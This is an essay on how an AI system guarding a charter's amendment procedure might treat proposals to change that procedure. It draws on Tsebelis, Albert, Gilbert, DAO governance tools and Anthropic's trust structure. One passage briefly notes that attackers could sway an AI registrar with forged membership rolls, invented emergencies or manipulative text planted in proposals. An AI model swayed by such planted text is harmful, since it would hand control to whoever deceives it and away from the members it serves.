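# How an AI that guards amendment procedures should respond to attempts to change those procedures

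## Amendment rules and the job of guarding them

Most states and organisations with a constitution, charter or bylaws also have a written amendment rule, which states who may propose a change, who votes on it, how many must agree and how long everyone has to wait. The legal scholar Richard Albert (2020) reports in *Constitutional Amendment in Constitutional Democracies* that over 96 per cent of the world's constitutions have one. Companies, clubs and blockchain projects have them too. A meta-amendment is a change to an amendment rule, such as cutting the majority that amendments need from three-quarters to three-fifths, raising it, or dropping a compulsory second vote.

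An organisation might give an AI system, here called a guard, the job of protecting its amendment rule. The guard would check that people follow the rule and, in some designs, would also carry out the result. Most of this work would be routine. Meta-amendments are the hard case because members are lawfully trying to change the rule the guard is meant to protect.

### How amendment rules work

The threshold is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass, and the rule must specify whether that share is counted from the votes cast or from the whole membership. *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (Markus Böckenförde, 2017), a handbook for constitution drafters, gives the example of a body of 100 in which 60 members vote for a proposal, 20 vote against and 20 abstain. The proposal has 75 per cent of the votes cast, so it clears a two-thirds threshold. If the rule requires two-thirds of the whole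 membership, the proposal needs 67 votes and fails, because abstentions then have the same effect as votes against. In India, an amendment needs both two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of more than half of all members.

A quorum, or turnout minimum, guards against a small number of voters deciding for everyone. Botswana approved several constitutional amendments in 2001 on a turnout below 5 per cent. For constitutions that set a minimum for referendums, Böckenförde gives a range from 40 per cent of the electorate in Denmark to 50 per cent in South Korea. If the minimum is high, opponents can defeat a proposal by staying at home, and even a popular change may fall short where polling stations are far away or the voter rolls are out of date.

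Delays and second votes slow the process down so that people have time to object. Estonia, Italy and Jamaica have procedures that require parliament to pass the same text twice, usually about three months apart. Other countries put a general election between the two votes. Some waive the wait if the majority is big enough. Finland's parliament can amend the constitution at once with five-sixths of the vote, or with two-thirds in two successive parliaments, with an election in between. The required majority alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a constitution is to change. Removing Finland's election requirement would be a meta-amendment just as much as changing the two-thirds, and a guard that checked only the size of the majority would miss it.

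Many constitutions also protect some provisions more than others. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change. Jamaica has three levels of entrenchment. Amending some provisions requires an absolute majority in both houses, amending others requires two-thirds in both houses, and amending the most protected requires two-thirds in both houses plus a referendum. The strongest form of entrenchment is the unamendable clause, a provision that cannot be amended at all, under either the constitution's text or a court ruling. More than 70 constitutions contain at least one.

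### Why a change to the amendment rule matters more

Unlike an ordinary amendment, which settles one question, a meta-amendment changes how likely every later proposal is to pass. Albert (2013), in *Why Entrench Formal Amendment Rules?*, quotes the political scientist John Burgess, who in 1891 called amendment rules "the most important part of a constitution". Albert also quotes the constitutional lawyer Akhil Amar, who says these rules matter so much because they set the conditions under which people can lawfully displace all the others.

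George Tsebelis's *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* describes how Michigan's 1850 constitution let voters call a convention to rewrite it only if a majority of everyone voting in that election said yes. A person who voted for governor but skipped the convention question in effect counted as a no. The question failed many times even though most of the people who answered it were in favour. In 1960 voters approved an amendment that eased the requirement. In April 1961 they called a convention by a margin of 23,421 votes, which would not have been enough under the old rule.

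Ohio's legislature tried the reverse in 2023. It knew that a citizens' amendment on abortion rights was heading for the November ballot, so it held a special election in August on raising the threshold for amendments from 50 to 60 per cent. Voters rejected the increase, with 57 per cent against. Three months later the abortion amendment passed with 57 per cent of the vote, which would not have been enough under the higher threshold.

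Oddly, the August measure also needed only half the votes to impose a 60 per cent requirement on later proposals. California's legislature put a remedy for this on the November 2026 ballot. As Ballotpedia's *Five states certify measures on vote thresholds for ballot initiatives and amendments* explains, a citizens' amendment that raises a vote requirement would itself have to meet the requirement it proposes. Sabino (2026), in *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States*, reported on 5 November that the measure was behind, with the count unfinished. There are formal results as well as political opinions on whether a change of threshold should have to meet such a test.

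### What an AI guard could be

A guard could take at least four forms. A registrar records adopted amendments and keeps the official text. A key-holder controls the accounts, permissions or programs through which an amendment takes effect, so it can block one. A monitor watches and reports. An adviser tells voters what a proposal would do or how to vote on it, but they can ignore the advice. One system may do several of these jobs.

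People already hold posts like this. In Australia, a constitutional amendment that voters have approved at a referendum still needs the Governor-General's assent. In *Policing Popular Sovereignty*, Palmerlee argues that Australia's tradition of political constitutionalism would probably call for the Governor-General to refuse assent to an anti-democratic amendment.

Automated key-holders exist as ordinary software in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members usually vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold and whose rules run as programs on a blockchain. OpenZeppelin's *Governance* documents widely copied building blocks for these programs, which count the votes, check the quorum and carry out whatever passed. The voting settings can change only through a passed proposal, so lowering the quorum takes the same kind of vote as any other proposal. Most such systems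 wait two days between the vote and its execution, according to Tally's *OpenZeppelin Governor*, so that users who think a proposal is malicious can withdraw their money first. An organisation can also appoint a guardian with the power to cancel proposals.

Amending the constitution of the blockchain Cardano takes 65 per cent of the active voting stake. A script checks certain proposals on submission and rejects any change of settings that would move the threshold for a new constitution outside the range of 65 to 90 per cent. The script guards an amendment rule without using AI, but it does not check proposals for a new constitution, which can replace the script itself. For those, Cardano relies on an elected committee that votes on whether each proposal is constitutional.

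AI in these roles is much rarer than the advertising suggests. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), in a version with data up to September 2026, classified 855 projects that combine crypto tokens and AI, and found 10 that describe AI agents as taking part in governance. Its examples include a voting delegate, an agent "CEO" and a set of debating "AI politicians", but no registrar of amendments. AI monitors that check whether an organisation has faithfully carried out a passed proposal are still a design idea, as the survey found no project that reports having one in production. It found AI advice on changing the voting rules in vendors' material, but not in any deployment it could verify.

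Research prototypes go a little further. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes tools that flag proposals whose code differs from the description voters read, which is close to what an amendment monitor would need. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes Ailve DAO, an attempt at an AI key-holder that manages all proposals and pays out funds by itself. The paper warns that outsiders could manipulate such an agent even if its aims perfectly matched its owners'.

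The adviser role has been tested most fully. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) ran an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs and report that its choices agreed strongly with the actual votes. This is only modest evidence that an AI could guard a procedure. The prompt told the model to pick the option that best served the organisation's long-term growth, not to protect a procedure. The model's inputs also included data on the course of the voting, which may account for some of the agreement. And a guard is most needed when the winning side is abusing the rules, but agreement with winners doesn't measure how well an AI would handle that.

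### An association of 100 members

Suppose an association's charter requires 75 of its 100 members to vote for any amendment, including one that changes the number 75. Abstaining then has the same effect as voting no, and any 26 members can block a change. Not all charters protect their amendment threshold this way. Tsebelis points to an Israeli Basic Law on Jerusalem in which one article takes 80 of the parliament's 120 votes to change, while the article that sets the 80-vote requirement takes only 61.

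The association has an AI registrar. When an amendment passes, the registrar updates the official text and puts the change into effect, for example by altering who can sign for the bank account. Until it acts, the vote has no practical result. Now suppose someone proposes lowering the threshold from 75 to 60. The registrar could follow one of four policies.

1. Hold the procedures fixed. The registrar carries out other amendments but never one that changes the 75-vote rule, however many members want it. Every other protection in the charter rests on that number, and nobody can gain anything by deceiving or pressuring a guard that will not move it.

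2. Accept every valid change. The registrar checks that the proposal followed the charter and won 75 votes, then puts it into effect whatever it contains. The charter belongs to the members, who agreed beforehand how they would change it, and a guard that overrides a valid vote substitutes its own judgement for theirs.

3. Defer to courts. The registrar suspends action and sends the question to a court or another human body, a step known as referral, and then does what that body decides. What a charter permits is a legal question, and judges can hear both sides, give reasons and correct one another on appeal.

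4. Test for capture. The registrar carries out the change unless it finds capture: a group using the change procedure to gain control that the others can no longer take back by the same procedure. This policy aims at the harm itself, so it could in principle stop a dangerous change and let a harmless one through.

Some legal scholars propose building AI agents in general to follow the law. Building the registrar this way would not by itself settle which of the four to choose, because the dispute is often about what the law allows.

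### Two opposite errors

A guard can fail by letting a capture through or by blocking a lawful change that the members want. Böckenförde describes the same two dangers for constitutions. A constitution that is too easy to change lets whoever is in government erode rights and institutions, while one that is too hard to change blocks necessary reforms and eventually loses its legitimacy.

People disagree about which danger is more immediate. In November 2026 North Dakotans voted on raising their threshold for constitutional amendments to 60 per cent. *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota's constitution* (North Dakota Monitor, 2026) reports that supporters thought the constitution too easy to change and too exposed to rich out-of-state groups. Opponents replied that the measure would let 40 per cent of voters plus one block an amendment. Voters rejected it by about 56 to 44 per cent.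 Most of the state's recent amendments had passed with more than 60 per cent, so the higher threshold would mainly have affected closely contested ones. South Dakota and Utah rejected higher thresholds on the same day, by double-digit margins according to Sabino.

The association example shows why it is hard to avoid both errors. Suppose 76 members vote to lower the threshold from 75 to 60, and consider two ways that vote could have come about.

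In the first, 60 of the 76 belong to an organised bloc. The other 16 go along because the bloc's leaders tell them amendments have become too difficult. A month later the bloc, which no longer needs anyone else, passes an amendment that gives its own people every seat on the board and raises the threshold to 95. To undo this, the 40 outsiders would need 55 of the bloc's 60 members to change sides.

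In the second case, 22 members have stopped voting over the years, which leaves 78 who take part. There is no bloc, but any four of the 78 can now block an amendment, and 76 of them want to end that.

The proposal's wording and the tally are the same in both histories, so a registrar that examines nothing else must treat them alike. It refuses both proposals under the first policy, leaving the 78 active members stuck, and enacts both under the second, letting the bloc take over. Referral and a test for capture can do better only if a judge or the registrar can tell the histories apart.

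In the second history, members may be unable to correct a mistaken refusal by voting again. If four more members stop voting, only 74 voters will remain, and no amendment, including the one that would repair the rule, will be able to pass even if all of them agree.

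## Recognising a proposal that changes the amendment rule

A proposal to replace the number 75 with 60 in the amendment rule is plainly a meta-amendment. Some proposals that appear to deal only with attendance, membership or notice periods also change who can amend the charter. A registrar that overlooks these cannot hold the rule fixed, refer the right questions to a court or test the right proposals for capture. Even a registrar that accepts every valid change must recognise them if the charter sets a stricter procedure for changing the amendment rule than for other changes.

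An AI can recognise a proposal that changes the amendment rule by comparing which groups could pass an amendment before the change and which could afterwards. This is more reliable than searching the text for words like "threshold", which would miss many such proposals.

### Comparing who can amend before and after

*An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (Tsebelis, 2025) starts from the idea of a veto player, an actor who must agree to a constitutional change for it to pass. A veto player can be one person, such as a president, or a body, such as a parliamentary chamber, which agrees by whatever majority the rules require.

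The comparison applies this idea to groups. A group is sufficient if it can pass an amendment when all its members agree, and a veto player is an actor that belongs to every sufficient group. In the association, every group of 75 or more is sufficient and no single member is a veto player. Lowering the threshold to 60 also makes every group of 60 to 74 sufficient.

The guard can make the comparison in five steps.

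1. Apply the proposal to a copy of the rules, including any definitions, bylaws and voting software that the amendment rule depends on.
2. For the current rules, write down every route by which an amendment can pass. For each route, record who may propose, which bodies must agree, who sits in them, what majority and attendance each one needs, and how long the process takes.
3. Work out the smallest sufficient groups for each route.
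4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the altered copy.
5. Compare the results. If the groups differ, or the time they need differs, the proposal is a meta-amendment whatever its title.

The association has about 2.4 × 10²³ groups of exactly 75 members, but nobody has to write them all out, because all votes count equally and the entry "any 75 members" covers them. If some provisions have stronger protection than others, the guard needs a separate comparison for each level of protection, and one for the amendment rule itself. Without that last comparison, a guard would miss that deleting the 80-vote requirement in Israel's Basic Law on Jerusalem takes fewer votes than meeting it.

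Two results in Tsebelis save some of this work. Adding a requirement never enlarges the set of changes that can pass, because it either blocks something or makes no difference, and the set never shrinks when an alternative route is added, because people can still use the old one. Many proposals loosen the rule in one way and tighten it in another, for example by dropping a second vote while raising the majority needed in the first, and for those the guard needs the full lists.

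The lists show which groups could amend, but those groups may not want to. Tsebelis uses the term "core" for the provisions that nobody can change, given both the rules and what the actors want. He imagines seven legislators at positions 1 to 7 on a line. If a change takes five votes, the core runs from 3 to 5, and if it takes six, from 2 to 6. If an existing provision is at 2.5, legislators 3 to 7 would all want to move it to the right, and their five votes are enough under the lower majority but not under the higher one. A provision at 4 can't be changed under either majority. Cutting the majority from six to five is a meta-amendment wherever the provision is, though it may have no immediate effect.

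### A lower quorum with the same three-quarters

Suppose instead that the association requires an amendment to win the votes of three-quarters of the members present, and that at least 90 of the 100 members must attend. Three-quarters of 90 is 67.5, so an amendment needs at least 68 votes. Someone now proposes cutting the quorum to 60, perhaps because too many meetings have failed for lack of attendance. The proposal leaves the three-quarters requirement in the text, but 45 votes could then be enough to pass an amendment, including one that changes the three-quarters requirement.

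Whether a particular group succeeds also depends on how many of the others turn up. The table assumes that no one outside the group votes yes.

| Size of the group | With a quorum of 90 | With a quorum of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Can never pass an amendment | Passes one only if exactly 15 of the 55 others attend |
| 60 | Can never pass an amendment | Passes one unless more than 20 of the 40 others attend |
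| 68 | Passes one only if exactly 22 of the 32 others attend | Passes one unless more than 22 of the 32 others attend |
| 75 | Passes one if at least 15 of the 25 others attend | Always passes one |
| 90 | Always passes one | Always passes one |

The guard should record that the smallest group that can ever pass an amendment shrinks from 68 to 45, and the smallest group that can pass one whatever the others do shrinks from 90 to 75. There is a reasonable case for the change, because under the old quorum any 11 members could block any amendment by staying away. But it is also dangerous because a bloc of 60, which could pass nothing before, now wins whenever at least half of its 40 opponents miss the meeting.

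This proposal would not change a general score of how hard a constitution is to amend. Tsebelis calculates such a score by adding up the majorities that the various bodies need, plus 0.01 for a provision such as a quorum, a repeated vote or a delay. The association's rule scores 0.76 both before and after the cut. He designed the index to compare 103 countries, whose scores run from 0.5 to 1.85. Such small adjustments may be good enough for that, but they are no use to a guard that has to judge one proposal.

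### Other indirect routes

Changing who may vote can have the same effect as changing the threshold. Suppose the charter requires three-quarters of all members to approve an amendment, and a bloc has 60 of the association's 100 members, 15 short of what it needs. If the board admits 60 new members loyal to the bloc, the bloc has 120 of 160 votes, which is exactly three-quarters. Removing 20 opponents from the original roll would also give it three-quarters, with 60 of 80 votes.

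Every new member alters the lists slightly, and people would soon ignore a guard that raised an alarm at each admission. The guard could instead run the comparison whenever a proposal changes the rules for joining, expelling members or weighting votes, or when the membership grows or shrinks by more than a fixed share in a year, say 5 per cent.

Dropping a second vote removes a veto player, as El Salvador did in 2025 when it opened a route that skips the second legislature. Merging two votes is harder to assess. Suppose a charter amendment needs the votes of 75 of 100 members and six of nine outside councillors. A proposal to simplify this would have all 109 people vote together and require three-quarters, or 82 votes. Any 82 members could then amend the charter without any councillor's vote, while the 75 members and six councillors who could amend it before would be one vote short. A guard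 that checked only for lower numbers would see the minimum rise from 81 votes to 82 and miss that the councillors had lost their veto.

A new amendment route can also bypass an existing body. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warns that a government without the necessary majority in parliament may put its amendment to a referendum instead, where a simple majority is usually enough (quoted in Tsebelis).

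A proposal can shorten a delay without changing any group on the list. If it cuts the wait between a vote and its taking effect from three months to three days, the same 75 members can still amend the charter, but the other 25 have less time to find a lawyer, change minds or leave. The guard should therefore record times as well as groups. Some delays also include a veto player, as in Finland, where an intervening election gives voters a say. Short notice can also make a low quorum more dangerous, because a meeting called two days ahead is more likely to draw 60 people than 90.

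Emergency clauses usually add another way to amend the charter. Suppose a proposal lets any five of the nine board members suspend procedural rules for as long as an emergency lasts. If that power extends to the charter's amendment rule, five people can set aside the 75-vote requirement. The guard has to check who declares the emergency, who can end it, whether the power extends to the amendment rule, and whether changes lapse afterwards. A ban on amendments during emergencies has the opposite effect, because whoever can declare an emergency can block any amendment.

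### Albert's distinction between amendment and dismemberment

Under this comparison, a quorum increase from 90 to 91 and the abolition of the members' vote both count as meta-amendments, though the second matters far more. Albert distinguishes changes by how deep they go. An amendment, in his sense, corrects or develops a constitution while keeping its basic design. What he calls a dismemberment may follow the same procedure, but it takes apart something fundamental, such as a basic right, a central part of the structure of government or the constitution's identity. By default, he would require a dismemberment to win the same kind of agreement that was needed to adopt the constitution.

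His distinction is independent of the before-and-after comparison. Abolishing elections to the association's board could be a dismemberment even if the same 75 members could still amend the charter, while raising the quorum by one is a meta-amendment but not a dismemberment.

One objection to the label "dismemberment" is that people disagree about what is fundamental. Some members would call the quorum cut to 60 routine, and others would say it ends majority control of the charter. An AI guard that decided between them would be using discretion the charter never gave it. The label can also miss gradual changes. Fifteen amendments could lower the threshold from 75 to 60 one vote at a time without any of them looking like a dismemberment, whereas the before-and-after comparison would flag all fifteen.

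Albert's remedy has its own difficulty. If a charter contains only one amendment procedure, a guard that demanded founding-level agreement for certain changes would itself be changing the amendment rule, by adding a requirement nobody had voted for.

Tsebelis's *Introduction* (2025) to the same book offers a more general objection, since he classifies constitutional changes by procedure rather than importance. *Brown v. Board of Education*, the ruling against racial segregation in American schools, mattered more than most laws, yet he counts it as an interpretation. He criticises doctrines that let judges strike down amendments because of their content, which he says "create confusion where there is a need for clarity". The same reasoning counts against sorting amendments by depth.

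If a spelling correction and a proposal to end board elections both won 75 votes, procedure alone couldn't distinguish them, so Albert's question is still worth asking. It is better suited to the people who judge proposals than to the software that sorts them. The before-and-after lists are the better trigger for special treatment because the guard can compute them and anyone can check them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

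The list can be hard to complete for a real organisation, such as the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its stock-market listing, describes a trust whose financially disinterested trustees can elect and remove a majority of directors through a special class of stock, Class T. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally.

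The filing's cover summary sets out who elects the directors but gives no majority for changing the trust's powers. Earlier documents give part of the answer. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says that a supermajority of stockholders can check the trustees, and that the size of this supermajority increases over time. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a database entry checked by an AI model, puts one version of the requirement at 85 per cent of voting power from November 2025. When the threshold rises on a schedule, the groups large enough to meet it can change without a new vote, so a guard has to know the date as well as the rule.

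*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no provision in the charter in force in early October 2026 that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares, so the trust could veto this way of removing its powers. Any way of dissolving the trust without its consent would have to be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Because loops expected another charter amendment before the listing, neither the 85 per cent figure nor the consent rule should be assumed to match the later terms.

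The founders' share shows how new stock can alter an amendment rule indirectly. Suppose, for illustration, that stockholders could override the trust with 85 per cent of all votes and that Class F counted towards the total. The public stockholders, with 49.9 per cent between them, could not reach 85 per cent without the founders' share. If a simple majority were enough, the founders could act alone. In both cases, creating the share would change the list even though the required percentage stayed the same.

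Control of that share may change. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that its votes are split in the same proportions as the public votes if most of the founders can't agree, and that it disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the filing also allows for the trust's own stock to end, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

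The trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, but the cover summary omits a check on one of them. According to the Chinese-language report *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for that seat, or that director's removal without cause, and send the decision to a vote of employees. In a dispute, the trust can therefore be sure of filling only three seats by itself. This matters for amendment because, under Delaware law, the board must propose a charter change before stockholders vote on it. The cover summary mentions employee stock that votes on "certain limited matters" but does not name them, so a guard working from the summary alone could not tell where the employees belong on its list.

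### Informal changes and uncertain voting blocs

The comparison starts from a proposal, so it misses changes that nobody proposes. Suppose the charter requires three-quarters of all members, and the chair rules that "members" means people who have paid this year's fee. If 78 have paid, the requirement drops from 75 votes to 59 without a vote.

Courts have reinterpreted other protected rules in this way. Honduras's constitution made presidential term limits unamendable, but Tsebelis describes how the constitutional court, under heavy pressure from the president, ruled the limits themselves unconstitutional. Bolivia's court did much the same in 2017, a year after voters had refused in a referendum to remove the limits. The written amendment rules stayed the same, but a majority of judges could now bypass them. Replacing the judges can be a first step towards such a ruling.

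A guard can catch some of this by repeating the comparison whenever an official ruling or a software update changes how people count votes or members. It should also repeat the comparison when the guard itself is updated, because a new version of the AI may interpret "members" differently from the old one.

Some informal changes are too diffuse for that. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman argues that the United States has a second, unwritten way of changing its constitution, in which a president claims a popular mandate and Congress passes laws that transform the existing order. He counts the New Deal laws of the 1930s as an example. Tsebelis replies that if such an easy route existed, supporters of the Equal Rights Amendment would have used it instead of the formal procedure, in which they failed to win three-quarters of the states. His argument shows that the informal route isn't available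 to everyone on demand, but a popular leader may still be able to use it occasionally. In 1962 Charles de Gaulle put the direct election of France's president to a referendum that most of the country's constitutional scholars considered unconstitutional. Voters approved it, and the critics then accepted the result. A president and a majority of voters were therefore a sufficient group in practice, though not on the critics' original reading of the constitution.

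Scholars also disagree about how much written amendment rules matter. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, whose study of 790 constitutions Tsebelis discusses, found that features of the written rules had no statistically significant effect, and they pointed to differences in political culture. Tsebelis disagrees and finds that more rigid constitutions change less often. A guard therefore has reason not to present its lists as a forecast. The lists are still useful for recognising meta-amendments, because a lower quorum lets 45 members do something they could not do before, whether or not they ever do it.

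Forecasting would require knowing who votes together, which is often uncertain. Tsebelis leaves preferences out of his index because they vary by issue and over time. Even counting parties can mislead, since several Mexican parties have signed agreements and then acted as a single party.

A small mistake about a bloc's size can greatly change the estimated chance of a takeover. Suppose the association's threshold is 60 votes, no outsider supports the bloc, and each bloc member independently follows its leaders 98 per cent of the time. A bloc of exactly 60 then has about a 30 per cent chance of passing an amendment, because a single defection defeats it. A bloc of 65 has a chance above 99 per cent. A registrar that mistook a bloc of 65 for one of 60 would think a takeover unlikely when it was almost certain. A bloc planning a takeover also has good reason to hide its size.

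## Deciding whether any amendment rule should be fixed for good

A registrar that refused every change to the amendment rule would not need to know how big any bloc was. It could instead refuse only changes that affect a listed set of core provisions, such as the members' right to vote on amendments at all, and allow other changes to the rule. Either policy makes some part of the charter permanent, so the designer has to decide whether any part should be permanent.

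### What a fixed rule prevents

If the threshold is fixed, the registrar refuses every attempt to lower it, so a bloc can't lower it in steps. Suppose instead that the threshold can be changed, and a bloc of 60 members wants to lower it from 75 to 60. The bloc may not find 15 outsiders willing to hand it full control, but it may find 15 who think 70 is reasonable. It then needs only 10 outsiders to lower the threshold to 65, and five to lower it to 60. Each step is valid under the rule then in force.

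The policy also blocks increases in the threshold. If a bloc gathered 75 votes, it could give its own people every seat on the board, but it could not then raise the threshold to 95, so any later group of 75 could reverse what it had done.

If an AI registrar weighs reasons for changing an amendment rule, an attacker can try to sway it with a forged membership roll, an invented emergency, or manipulative text planted in a proposal. These tricks are much less effective against a registrar that accepts no fact as grounds for changing the rule.

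If an amendment rule were fixed for good, attackers would shift from trying to change it to disputing what counts as a change. South Africa's constitution of 1909 protected the voting rights of Cape citizens officially called Coloured, meaning people of mixed ancestry. Parliament could remove those rights only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. In 1955 the government enlarged the Senate from 48 to 89 seats and packed it with supporters, and the next year it won the two-thirds vote it needed. The two-thirds rule itself never changed, so a guard would have had to block a law about the size of the Senate to stop this.

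So a fixed rule removes only some of the need for judgement. The registrar still has to allow ordinary changes in membership without letting a bloc fill the roll with its supporters, and someone has to decide how much change is too much.

### Binding people who never agreed

People who adopt a fixed rule bind others who had no say in it, possibly to something terrible. In March 1861 the US Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment giving Congress power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it. If enough had, a guard following the first policy would have had grounds to refuse the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865.

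Fixing an amendment rule for good also makes ordinary mistakes in it permanent. Suppose an amendment needs 75 votes and the association keeps inactive members on its roll. If 100 members vote at first and 2 per cent of the remaining voters stop each year, there would be too few to pass an amendment after 15 years, or after 29 years at 1 per cent. Members who noticed the problem in year ten, when about 82 still voted, would have enough votes to fix it, but the registrar would not let them.

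People who cannot change a rule lawfully may change it some other way. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, every state legislature had to agree to an amendment. In 1787, the drafters of a new constitution avoided that requirement by declaring that it would take effect once conventions in nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. Americans have long accepted the result as lawful, but a guard enforcing the Articles would have rejected it. The next group to bypass the rules may have worse intentions and can cite the same precedent.

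An association's members can at least resign and found another one, though they would lose the old one's money, whereas most citizens can't easily leave their state and found a new one.

### Barber's reasons for entrenchment

*Why entrench?* (Barber, 2016) starts from an institution's default rules, meaning the quorum, number of votes and approvals it requires for most decisions. The institution's founders should have had good reasons for choosing these rules, so making one area of law harder to change needs an explanation.

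Perry (2015), in *Entrenching and Undercutting*, summarises the explanations Barber accepts. Stability and the identity of the state can support any kind of entrenchment. Other reasons support only a particular kind:

- If lawmakers forget the arguments against a change, the rules can require them to refer to those arguments first.
- If lawmakers may act in a moral panic, the rules can make them deliberate for longer.
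- If a national legislature may push a region around, the rules can require the region's consent.

Barber's point is that the protection should fit the reason, and he thinks it sometimes doesn't, as with the filibuster in the US Senate.

By that standard, a permanent rule is hard to defend. A delay is enough to guard against a panic, because panics pass. A ban meant to protect a region no longer serves it if the region agrees to the change. In the association, if the worry is that leaders will mislead 16 members, the registrar can publish a plain statement of what 60 votes would allow and require a waiting period before the vote.

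Stability and identity come closer to justifying permanence, but they are better reasons for fixing a principle than for fixing a number. Few members would say the association had become a different body if its threshold changed from 75 votes to 74. *Democratic revisability and the legitimacy of constitutional entrenchments* argues that entrenching democratic procedures and individual rights is less problematic than entrenching cultural traditions or economic policy. By that standard, a permanent guarantee of one vote per member is much easier to justify than a permanent membership fee. The 75-vote threshold falls between the two, because it is part of the democratic procedure but the procedure would survive a different number.

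This case against permanence has a gap. The three specific reasons concern lawmakers who are forgetful, frightened or overbearing. A bloc that wants control of the association may be none of these, and it will still want control after a year's delay. The need for outside votes stops a patient bloc, and the threshold already creates that need. The argument for fixing the threshold permanently is strongest where outsiders might give the bloc their votes without realizing what they were giving up.

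### Gilbert's argument that entrenched rules change only in small steps

Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, argues that entrenchment makes changes small as well as rare. In his simplest example, the tax rate is 1 per cent and three legislators would prefer 2, 10 and 20 per cent. By majority vote they could raise it to 10. If the vote must be unanimous, the legislator who prefers 2 per cent will refuse any rate of 3 per cent or more, because it would be no closer to 2 than the present rate. A larger majority has to include people who are already nearly satisfied and will accept only small changes.

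The same thing happens in the association. Suppose the charter sets annual dues at $20, and the members' preferred figures are spread evenly from $1 to $100. Each member votes for whichever figure is closer to their own. If a change needs 75 votes, the highest figure that can pass is $31. If it needs 60, the highest is $61. The median member wants about $50, which could pass under the 60-vote rule but not the 75-vote rule.

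Suppose the members raise the dues to $31, and then everyone's preferred figure goes up by $10. The 75-vote rule allows a further rise to $40, but by then members in the middle want about $60. The dues keep changing and never catch up. Gilbert calls this entrenchment failure, because the dues are neither stable nor in line with what members want. It happens when opinion moves slowly in one direction. A sudden shift in opinion can make a large change possible even with a high threshold.

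His evidence is suggestive. A direct test would need votes on alternatives that never reached a ballot, so he looks at American ballots with two conflicting proposals. In 24 of 37 such cases, the proposal closer to existing law won more votes. Chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about one time in twenty. He also cites France's Fourth Republic, which spent four years on constitutional reform, passed only minor changes in 1954 and collapsed in 1958. But a crisis in Algeria helped bring it down, and might have been enough by itself.

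Gilbert limits his argument to rules that are hard, but not impossible, to change. It still applies to the other rules in a charter whose amendment threshold is permanent. Members can change the dues, but only in small steps, and they can never lower the threshold that keeps the steps small. Gilbert's follow-up, *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (2019), adds that changing a law can have fixed costs, which a minor improvement may not justify.

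A drafter would also find it hard to choose the right permanent threshold. Alabama and Japan have almost identical amendment rules, yet Alabama amends its constitution about eight times a year and Japan had never amended its own when Gilbert wrote in 2017. He suggests that Alabamans may agree with one another more than the Japanese do. If so, the right threshold depends on how much future members will disagree, which a drafter can only guess.

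However, one part of the argument favours a fixed rule. If a high threshold lets small changes through more easily than large ones, a cut from 75 to 74 is more likely to pass than a cut from 75 to 60. The meta-amendments that pass will then tend to be small ones that people overlook, as in stepwise lowering.

Gilbert's remedy for entrenchment failure is a convention that bargains over many provisions at once. A member who dislikes higher dues might accept them in exchange for something else, and France adopted a whole new constitution in a single vote in 1958. This is a problem for a guard of a permanent amendment rule, because a convention can replace that rule along with everything else. The guard removes the remedy if it refuses the new charter, but if it accepts, anyone can escape the fixed rule by proposing a new charter. Cardano's script allows this kind of escape, and its committee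 has to watch for it.

### Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law

Germany's Basic Law, in force since May 1949, protects some parts of the constitutional order from amendment and allows the rest to be changed. The amendment rule, Article 79(2), requires approval by two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. Article 79(3) prohibits any amendment, however much support it has, that affects the division of the country into states, the states' participation in principle in lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the federal system.

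The two-thirds requirement is not on that list. A guard that enforced the list word for word would let the two houses lower the threshold to three-fifths if two-thirds of each agreed. If the guard considered the list's purpose instead, it might object that too low a threshold endangers the democratic principle, but the text gives no figure for what is too low.

Article 79(3) of the German constitution does not list itself among the provisions it protects, and scholars dispute whether two-thirds of both houses could repeal it. Those who think so argue that the drafters listed what could not be amended and left this article off the list. Parliament could then abolish the protection in one amendment and the protected principles in the next. The prevailing view among German constitutional lawyers is that this would make the clause pointless, and that a body whose power to amend comes from the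 constitution cannot remove the limits on that power. New Zealand has the same gap in an ordinary statute. Changing certain election rules there takes three-quarters of parliament or a referendum, but a simple majority could repeal the section that sets this requirement.

A designer can avoid disputes over whether a clause that bars amendments can itself be amended by having the clause include itself among the provisions it protects, as Honduras did. This does not stop people from replacing the whole constitution. Under Article 146, Germany's Basic Law ends when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect, and scholars disagree about whether the Basic Law's protected principles would bind the new constitution.

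### The Honduran term limit

Honduras's 1982 constitution went much further than Germany's. Article 239 limited presidents to a single term, and Article 374 prohibited any amendment of that limit. Article 374 also protected itself and Article 373, which lets Congress amend the constitution by a vote of two-thirds of its members in two successive yearly sessions. Honduras had therefore fixed its amendment rule for good, as the first policy recommends.

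It added penalties as well. An official who tried to change the term limit would lose office and could not hold one again for ten years. Promoting re-election carried five to ten years in prison, according to Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019), in *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?*

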